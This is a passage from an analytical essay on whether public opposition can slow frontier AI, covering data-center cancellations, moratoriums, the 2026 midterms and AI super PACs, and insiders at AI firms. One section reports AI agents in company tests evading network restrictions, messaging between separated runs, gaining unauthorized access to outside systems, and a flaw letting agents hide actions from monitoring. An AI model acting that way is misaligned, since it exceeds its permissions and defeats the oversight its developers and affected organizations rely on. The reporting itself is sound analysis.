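Miller's argument also depends on the backlash coming early enough. He guessed that unemployment would provoke one within 5 to 20 years. A commenter on his essay feared that people would not take the threat to their jobs seriously until AI could nearly replace them, and that by then they might have lost the bargaining power to do anything about it. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that fear more reasonable than it was in 2023. Permit refusals, rather than stigma, have stopped projects so far, though stigma may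 yet become a serious obstacle.

### How many data centers opponents have stopped

Jefferson Public Radio reports that the number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. These groups collect signatures, fill public meetings and sue, and sometimes remove the officials who approved a project. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month.

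The figures that newspapers quote most often come from Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025, defines its two categories this way:

- A project is blocked if local authorities refuse it, or if the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. If the developer then proposes something similar nearby, the new plan counts as a separate project.
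- A project is delayed if opposition has disrupted its original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

The second category is very broad. It includes a $3 billion project near Midlothian, Virginia, whose approval the county postponed in July 2024 and granted that October. Of the $64 billion in the title, only $18 billion was blocked. Reports since then have mostly given a combined figure:

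| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the first quarter's total was the largest on record, and Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, gives a lower figure for the second quarter. Some reports add the two figures to get nearly $200 billion, which could double-count a project that opponents delayed in February and blocked in May.

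Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, counts only cancellations. It found 25 in 2025. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that Heatmap's total for 2026 had reached at least $260 billion by the end of September, about half of it in the last three months. Developers canceled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because developers disclose the cost of only about 60 percent of projects. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives $64 billion for the third quarter, half of Heatmap's figure. These totals differ too much to rely on heavily, but opponents are clearly stopping far more than they did two years ago.

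Dollars are also a poor measure of lost computing, because some developers announce only the cost of the buildings while others include the chips, which can cost more than everything else combined. The projects Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and were worth a little over $50 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $260 billion canceled in 2026 would have bought about 24 gigawatts, but the lost capacity is much smaller if many of the recent figures include chips.

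A canceled gigawatt may not reduce how much gets built, since developers sometimes propose several sites and expect to build on only one. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026), citing the research firm DatacenterHawk, reports that North American tenants leased a record 13.5 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, the same quarter in which Heatmap's count of cancellations rose fastest. The opposition had not stopped expansion, but it may be making space harder to find. Only 1.8 percent of the world's leasable capacity was vacant, down from 3.5 percent a year earlier, so a company that loses a site can't easily move into an empty building.

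Industrial Info Resources (2026) counts 2,441 American data centers due to begin construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion. Heatmap's cancellations equal about a tenth of that. If frontier developers lost a tenth of one year's planned additions and replaced none of it, the delay would be about eleven days, based on the earlier illustration.

Opponents may also get credit for delays they didn't cause. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays only on local opposition oversimplifies them. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the projects due in 2026 would open late or possibly never. Sightline listed shortages of power and grid equipment as causes, alongside community opposition. In February the firm knew of only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center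 boom hits delays* (2026).

### Where the blocked projects went

The largest project listed as blocked in Data Center Watch's first report was a $14 billion plan by the developer Tract for Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. In August, Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the first plan as blocked because it treats a new site as a new project.

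That single plan made up nearly four-fifths of the $18 billion. Developers also revived another blocked project on the list, a $500 million data center near Richmond, Virginia, with a third of the original floor space and on a part of the site that needed no rezoning. So by the time the group published its total, developers had revived, at least in some form, plans that accounted for about $14.5 billion of it.

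A data center project in North Carolina seems to have moved about a hundred miles. According to Understanding AI, a developer withdrew a proposal in Matthews and then proposed a similar one to the north, in Stokes County. One reader objected that this was hardly the same project, since the Matthews site covered 120 acres and the Stokes County plan covers 1,800 acres beside a coal power plant. If the second project did replace the first, the people of Matthews may have helped bring about a much bigger data center.

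Data center developers permanently lose some sites. Amazon bought a former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, for $427 million in 2026 and planned four data center buildings there. In October it agreed never to build data centers on the site, according to a Washington Post report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). It will instead build housing and other buildings, and give 25 acres to the county. The county already has about 233 data center buildings, and the reported terms don't prevent Amazon from building more elsewhere in the county.

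Nobody has traced every canceled project, so the share that relocates is unknown. A developer whose customer needs computing power has a strong reason to look for another site, while one that was only speculating may give up. Canceling a speculative project barely affects AI companies. Developers can also build abroad. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was building a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates.

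### Moratoriums on new construction

A moratorium can prevent this kind of relocation if it covers a large enough area. These are the main statewide and national attempts in the United States:

| Place | What it would pause | How long | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Construction of AI data centers | Until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation | Bill introduced in March, not passed |
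| Maine | New data centers of 20 megawatts or more | Into 2027 | Passed by legislators, vetoed by the governor |
| New York | State permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | One year | In force since July |
| Texas | New connections to the electricity grid | While the state audits projects | Ordered by the governor in the summer |

Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the national bill. Its proposed pause is unusual because it has no fixed end and would last until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. Every company that wanted to build would have a strong reason to accept regulation, which would give supporters of a serious law a lot of leverage. The same pressure could lead Congress to rush through a weak law, since Congress would decide what counted as comprehensive. Understanding AI reported that one forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero" chance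 of passing while Republicans controlled Congress. The new Democratic majorities could bring it to a vote, but Trump could veto it, and many Democrats have not supported it.

New York's pause was the first to cover a whole state. At the prices above, a building at the order's 50-megawatt threshold costs around $500 million, so the order exempts small data centers but applies to nearly any site useful for frontier training. But it covers only state permits, and a developer that already has them can continue.

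The Texas order probably affects far more computing power. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that about 1,800 projects are waiting for audits. Yet three of the world's four busiest leasing markets that quarter were in Texas, so customers evidently expected the pause to end or had found ways around it. For instance, a data center with its own gas turbines can start operating without a grid connection.

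More than 300 cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoriums. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes how many now do so before anyone has proposed a project. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached its neighbors, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because its water supply is limited. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's moratorium does not apply.

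Counts of canceled projects don't include these early bans, and some of the bans may never affect a project. Together, though, they narrow developers' choice of sites, especially if they spread to places with cheap land and spare electricity. Bans can also be reversed. TechRadar reports that a Texas county rescinded its ban after a developer sued.

Seventeen ballot measures on data centers advanced during the 2026 election cycle and ten failed to advance, according to Data Center Watch. Some concern zoning or would let residents vote on new projects, so they could block a data center. Others set noise limits, restrict water and energy use, or require financial guarantees from developers that receive tax breaks. A company that expects to earn billions from a site would probably pay to meet a noise limit rather than abandon the project.

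Goldman Sachs has reportedly estimated that moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Like the similar 41 percent estimate mentioned earlier, this is the share exposed to a moratorium, and the share lost would be far smaller. If half of the exposed capacity is in places that pass a moratorium, half of that has no exemption or earlier permit, and half of that is not rebuilt elsewhere, the loss is 45 percent × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 percent. In the earlier illustration, a loss of that size for a single year causes a delay of about six days. All three fractions are guesses, and a national moratorium would make the first and last much higher.

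Dagens PS reports that Goldman also expects only about 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, and about 50 percent for 2028. On that forecast, some of the capacity that a moratorium would delay will be late anyway. Adding Goldman's 45 percent to the 40 percent that it expects to miss the 2027 schedule would count many of the same buildings twice.

### Whether any of this has reached frontier training

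No restriction is publicly known to have stopped a campus that an AI developer was using to train frontier models. Most of the best-known local victories stopped proposed projects, many of them from companies that build data centers to rent out. The New Brunswick project was tiny by industry standards. The project in Howell Township, Michigan, reportedly for Meta, was worth about $1 billion. The company withdrew it after hundreds of residents came to a planning meeting and the township passed a six-month moratorium. Meta could have used the site for research, but it would have been small next to the largest training campuses.

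Saline, also in Michigan, is a more relevant test because the $16 billion campus there is meant for OpenAI. Local people voted against it, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Howell and Saline are about an hour apart, and both communities objected strongly. Two cases can't prove much, but developers plausibly fight hardest for the sites that matter most to them. If so, the most important campuses would also be the hardest for local groups to stop, and the overall share of projects canceled would overstate the effect on frontier AI.

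The pauses in New York and Texas could still affect a frontier developer. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would build data centers in both states as part of a $50 billion plan. Since work already under way can usually continue, the effect would fall mainly on models due in 2028 or 2029, and only if the states renewed the pauses.

Opponents can also keep fighting a campus after it wins approval. In Virginia they have gone on to oppose the substations and transmission lines that approved data centers need, which require separate hearings. A frontier campus that keeps growing will need more of both, and a year's delay to a new power line could leave thousands of chips that the company has already bought sitting idle. The company might run them on gas turbines at the site instead, but neighbors could oppose the turbines too.

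## AI as an election issue

Local groups fight data centers one at a time. A legislature could restrict all of them at once, or restrict training itself, so people who want delay have good reason to follow elections. But a lot has to happen between a voter disliking AI and a developer finishing its next model later. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted in the midterms, the elections for Congress that fall halfway through a president's term. The results took the country well through the early steps and left the later ones about as hard as before:

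| Step | What it takes | United States in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | AI matters enough to voters to change whom they choose | Widespread dislike, but most voters care more about other issues |
| Candidates | Politicians run on restricting AI | Many did, mostly by opposing data centers |
| Seats | Enough of them win | Democrats take over both houses in January |
| Bills | A real restriction passes the House and gets 60 votes in the Senate | No comprehensive federal law |
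| Signature | The president signs, or two-thirds of each house override his veto | Trump opposes slowing AI |
| Enforcement | Officials apply the law and developers can't get around it | Up to Trump's administration until January 2029 |

Candidates took up the issue within a single election cycle. No Democratic campaign ad mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle, according to Politico figures cited by ynet (2026). Some Republicans changed sides. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers.

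Worried incumbents like Abbott can act before anyone votes, so pressure on them is the fastest way for public opinion to affect developers, but it may not be very reliable. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Texas kept issuing some permits during Abbott's pause until a watchdog group noticed. Abbott still lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who said it was a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

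### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Newspapers reported the combined figure, 56 percent. The combined figure was about 90 percent for corruption and about the same for the cost of living.

The sample included only people who voted, so it leaves out those who dislike AI but didn't vote. Several networks may also have reported the same survey. In 2025, the research firm SSRS ran one poll for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC (CBS News, 2025). If they kept that arrangement, matching figures on CNN and NBC aren't independent evidence.

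The question combined AI with data centers, so people worried about their electricity bills and people worried about extinction would have given the same answer. Respondents could also call as many issues major as they liked. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the result as a majority calling data centers "a top issue", but 56 percent is far below the 90 percent that other issues received. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

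The poll doesn't measure how many votes the issue changed. Suppose 56 of 100 voters call AI a major factor. Of those, 36 might have voted Democratic anyway, 18 might have voted Republican anyway, and two might have switched from the Republican to the Democrat. Those two switches would change the margin by four points, enough to decide a close race. But the poll could have found the same 56 percent if nobody had switched.

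Opposition to data centers is also too common to predict how someone votes. In the NBC poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans were opposed but still voted Republican. CBS News (2026) reported that in Ohio, people who opposed local data centers favored the Democrat Sherrod Brown for the Senate, as did people who thought the economy was bad. Many voters presumably belonged to both groups.

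Other evidence has similar problems. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But the advocacy group Climate Power publicized the poll, and voters can prefer a party on an issue without choosing their candidate because of that issue. Mollman's *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026) cites a Newsweek finding that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. But Republicans supported data centers more than Democrats did, and Republicans had a terrible year. A better test would compare Republicans who supported data centers with Republicans in similar districts who opposed them. Interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign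 would be better still.

The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. Democrats would probably have won the House even if data centers had not been an issue, but the issue may well have decided a few close races, especially where a candidate made it central to the campaign.

Politicians may respond to the 56 percent figure even if it exaggerates the effect. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear "being on the wrong side of voters" on AI much more than they fear the industry's money. A senator who believes that a colleague lost his seat over AI will vote accordingly, whether or not the belief is true.

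### Two networks and their win rates

Much of the money in the fight over AI policy came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light national rules in place of state laws. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, formed a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First, and its funders include Amodei. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not fund election campaigning.

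NDTV Profit reported after the vote that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Comparing the two win rates, 85 percent and 59 percent, is not very informative because Leading the Future gave to many candidates who were going to win anyway.

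Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent in 2026. A group that backed 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in even contests could expect about the same rate, 44 winners out of 48, even if it had no effect on any race. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

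The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to HR NEWS (2026), Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, less than a third of it in competitive races, and still had $34 million in cash.

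Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. In the general election, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. It also spent about $500,000 each on the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Both lost, although the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his seat.

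Public First helped the Democrat Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, defeat a sitting Republican. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on the Republican Rhett Marques, who later lost in a district redrawn to favor his party. Democrats won most of these races regardless of which network had helped, so the results don't distinguish the effect of AI money from that of the national swing.

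Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that he will support his backers' policies either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

### Why the spending totals disagree

The totals differ because people count different groups, dates and kinds of spending. Federal filings record what a super PAC spends to support or oppose a candidate for Congress. Sledge's figure for the primaries and the TechCrunch figure cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* together give an approximate split between the networks. White (2026) counted all AI-focused super PACs together in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*.

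| Count | Industry side | Regulation side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two networks, as NDTV Profit reported after the vote | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | Over $117 million |
| The two networks' filings to late October, from Sledge, HR NEWS and UA.News | About $35 million | About $24 million | About $59 million |
| Politico's count of groups on each side, from ynet | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | $72.3 million |
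| All AI-focused super PACs to November 3, from White | Not split this way | Not split this way | $79 million |

The gap between $59 million and $117 million may have an ordinary explanation. Filings on congressional races leave out races for governor, such as Donalds's, and issue ads by affiliated nonprofits. Networks also give money to other committees. Public First transferred $3 million to one that supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws and won a seat in the House. If both committees counted that money, it would appear twice. Spending in the last week of the campaign probably accounts for some of the rest.

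White's total is higher than the late-October one partly because it includes smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which spent more than $1 million against Flint. Politico's figure for the industry side is very close to the $27.4 million that Leading the Future spent on primaries alone, so it may leave out most general-election spending.

By any of these counts, AI money was a small part of election spending. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

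### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's clearest success was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat, and in November 2025 the network named him as its first target. He was nowhere near the front of the field then, and the attack by a $100 million industry campaign raised his profile, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

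On June 23, Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39.1 to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending for him vary:

- About $13.2 million is the Public First network's total from federal filings.
- NDTV Profit gives $15 million for the same network, which may include spending outside those filings.
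- Politico's $19 million covers supporters of regulation more broadly. Added to the $8 million against him, it gives the total in Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Bores therefore had more AI money behind him than against him. But Lasher had $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and endorsements from Bloomberg, Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman. Including Bloomberg's group, outside spending against Bores or for Lasher came to about $18 million, close to the highest estimate for Bores.

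Bores might have lost by more or by less without the AI money on either side. The attacks could have cost him four points, but they also drew attention to a little-known candidate as someone the AI industry wanted to stop. His defeat is therefore hard to treat as proof that voters reject AI regulation or that $8 million can reliably end a career.

The industry spent the money to scare other legislators, and by that measure the result looks worse for it. A legislator considering a safety bill could now expect a rich opponent but also an even richer ally, and Rutinel and Wiener both won after writing such laws. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. The threat has weakened, but Leading the Future still plans to spend in 2028.

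### From seats to a signature

When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, even if all their own members vote in favor. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, stressed the 60-vote requirement in his statement on the results. The requirement favors his network because it can succeed by helping to block a bill, while Public First needs to get one passed.

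The same hurdle protects state laws, because most bills to override them would need 60 votes in the Senate. The cryptocurrency industry has already struggled to reach that number. International Business Times UK's *'They're F\*\*ked'* reports that the industry's main bill stalled in the Senate in September, before the party it had spent heavily against won control.

Trump could sign a narrow bill, perhaps on child safety or electricity bills, since Republicans also saw the exit polls. He could also find it awkward to veto a large spending bill over one section on AI. Neither kind of bill seems likely to produce a cap on training. The investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV (2026) that he expects no sweeping new laws before 2029, when Trump leaves office.

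Congress can investigate without Trump's consent. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology companies many subpoenas, and Representative Greg Casar wants House Democrats to make AI a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Hearings could expose how far companies have automated their own research, even though they don't delay training runs.

Governors may be able to do more, and sooner. Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia both won after campaigning partly on a moratorium on data centers. Texas has about a quarter of the American data center capacity due to open by 2030. If a pause there deprived frontier developers of a quarter of one year's added capacity and they replaced none of it, the delay in the earlier illustration would be about a month. They would surely replace some, and much of the capacity due before 2029 is already under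 construction. Still, state moratoriums are the most direct way for the midterms to reduce compute, and they don't require Congress to act.

### Whether investors slowed AI before politicians could

An election can also reduce investment before anyone passes a law. If investors expect restrictions, they sell shares in the companies that build data centers, and lenders charge those companies higher interest. Companies with weaker finances then build less, and AI developers have less compute to rent.

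The first part happened within days, in the $3 trillion crash mentioned earlier. On Wednesday, November 4, the S&P 500 rose, but companies that build data centers and make power equipment fell, some by 20 percent or more, according to finanzen.at's *The AI Selloff Is Getting Worse*. On Thursday nearly everything fell. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.5 percent, Nvidia lost 9.3 percent and its rival AMD lost 17.3 percent, NDTV reported. On Friday the Nasdaq gained 1.09 percent, recovering about a fifth of Thursday's loss.

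The timing and order of the share declines suggest that the election mattered. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* reports that the largest cloud companies' shares held up on Wednesday because some investors hoped slower construction would reduce their spending. On Thursday Amazon and Alphabet fell far less than the smaller firms that rent out computing power. Investors seem to have feared limits on construction more than limits on AI models.

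But those smaller firms also had the most trouble raising money. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, and chip and data center shares had already risen a lot, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Many investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The vote may simply have given nervous shareholders a reason to sell. It's hard to tell how much of the fall the vote caused, and MacCarthy and Klaus, who blame overinvestment, could be right about most of it.

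UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028. If frontier developers lost 30 percent of one year's additions, the delay in the illustration would be about five weeks. A loss that large assumes that every threatened project fails and nobody replaces it.

Early coverage of the sell-off described worried investors but named no company that had cut its building plans in response. It may have been too soon for cuts to be public, since large companies often announce spending changes with their quarterly results. Even a frontier developer that can still raise money, as Anthropic did that month, could lose compute if the smaller companies it rents from can't afford to borrow.

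### A shorter path in Britain

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its own bills, and no president can veto them, so public pressure could produce a law there much faster than in the United States. But LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion article from April 2026, warns the governing party against copying American resistance to AI, even though it accepts that AI is becoming a mass political issue. It argues that Britain depends too much on American technology investment to risk losing it, and should focus on sharing the gains from AI and protecting workers. A British restriction could bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but most frontier training happens in the United States, where British voters have no say.

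## Seeking influence inside companies and governments

Elections affect AI developers slowly, through parties, legislatures and courts. Influence-seekers try to affect decisions more directly by taking a job at a developer, a seat on its board or a post in government. They want to make the decisions themselves, or at least work beside the people who do, whereas protesters put pressure on those people and lobbyists try to persuade them.

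Money can buy such a position. Landau-Taylor (2025) reports in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose leaders worried about AI, directed $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In return, the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board.

### The case for a cautious insider

The argument for working inside goes roughly like this:

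1. A small number of people decide how fast the most capable models improve.
2. Insiders know what the models can do and what has gone wrong, often before the public does.
3. Decision-makers trust colleagues more than they trust critics.
4. If a cautious person turns a position down, someone less cautious will take it.
5. So a cautious person can change more from inside than from outside.

The conclusion also requires insiders to stay cautious once they have a salary, shares and friends at the company.

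### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the formal right to do it. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers and have put a lot of both into AI safety.

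Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors, changed sides. Altman returned after five days, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever left the company the following year.

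OpenAI's old board probably wasn't trying to slow AI down, though people often describe the affair that way. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded that the old one had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. The outcome still weakens the first step of the argument. The directors could not enforce their decision without the support of the staff and the main investor, and a long halt to training would have cost both groups a lot of money.

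Investors have even more at stake now. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An executive who wanted to stop for a year would still have to honor many of those commitments. Rosenbacke and colleagues think each company should name the person who can stop a model and show that the power works, by using it or by testing it in front of outsiders. OpenAI's directors used their power, but the attempt failed.

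### What insiders know and who listens to them

Insiders can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they don't always understand it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

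Anthropic learned about its own problems even later, though it already had the evidence. It took OpenAI's public disclosure of the break-in to get Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its tests. The search found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

Outside evaluators may get some of the same access without joining the company. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have delivered only part of this, because they also want to protect trade secrets. Even partial access can be useful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the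 nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators can only warn, since nothing obliges the company to stop when they object.

Employees have more leverage because companies need them. In late July 2026 more than 1,000 people at the major AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for a mechanism to slow development. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 150 million views. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's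 staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with others.

Coxon got this attention by leaving. His years inside helped him as a public critic, since a stranger who had written the same words would have reached far fewer people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, gave similar warnings and stayed. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and he admits that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, that is, getting it to act as people intend. A person who takes a safety job but would never quit or speak in public gives up much of the leverage the job provides.

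### Whether worried people sped AI up

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, thinks people who warned about superintelligence did more than almost anyone to bring it closer. Landau-Taylor finds them at the start of three leading companies:

| Company | Link to people worried about AI |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met a DeepMind founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, also invested early. |
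| OpenAI | Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject and helped to found the company months later. |
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 over safety. They soon received $500 million from FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to effective altruism. |

He adds that from 2015 leaders of effective altruism invited the heads of AI companies to recruit at their conferences, which supplied a substantial share of the top researchers. He also recalls asking two prominent figures in 2013 whether raising the alarm might inspire people to build the thing they feared. He writes that both agreed it might, but neither seemed very interested in the question. Nobody can check his memory of a private conversation, but the investments and foundings are well documented.

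These examples show that worried people were involved, but not that their involvement made AI arrive sooner. The best reply is that most of this progress would have happened anyway. Neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests by 2012, before OpenAI existed, and large technology companies were already hiring the researchers who built them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chips kept getting cheaper for unrelated reasons. Somebody would probably have trained a large language model on much of the internet by the early 2020s.

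This reply is more convincing about the technology than about the race. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but kept it from the public, and hurried out a product only after OpenAI's success. Without OpenAI, the rush of investment that began in 2023 might have come a year or two later, though that is a guess. The motive for founding OpenAI also fits Landau-Taylor's account, since Musk wanted a counterweight to Google because he thought Google was careless about safety.

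Anthropic's case is more mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, until ChatGPT had started one. Four years later Anthropic was ahead in that race while also calling for restraint, as Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can pull the others toward better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and that this works best when the careful company is in front. He admits that being in front also accelerates the field. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

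OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a decent example of this. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best company's practices are far from good enough. So the disagreement is mostly about how safe a careful company can make a very capable model. Someone should want Anthropic in the lead if they think care can reduce the danger to almost nothing, and wish it had never started if they think nobody knows how to do that.

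The argument that AI would have come anyway, because rivals would quickly have filled OpenAI's or Anthropic's place, implies that founding these companies did little harm. It also implies that a pause at either would do little good, which is awkward for people who use the argument.

### Posts in government

People worried about AI also went to work for governments. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the institute's American counterpart. Jason Matheny, who once researched threats to human survival at Oxford, rose through the American security agencies and then became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the government. Landau-Taylor notes that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million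 in 2023 for work on AI governance, to spend as Matheny saw fit.

The two institutes gave governments staff who could competently test frontier models, which they had mostly lacked before. But the institutes tested models by agreement with the developers and could not hold one back. Their political support was also fragile. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the US government took a frontier model off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which officials could have used without any institute.

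Landau-Taylor expects seeking influence in government to backfire. He thinks that a government persuaded of AI's importance will fund it for military purposes, as the United States has done with other powerful technologies, and that the same researchers will continue their work in military laboratories. By late 2026 the US government had neither halted frontier AI through regulation nor taken it over, but its growing interest in the models' capabilities is at least compatible with his forecast. An official who joined the government to slow AI can't control how colleagues act on the same warnings.

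### How it looks to everyone else

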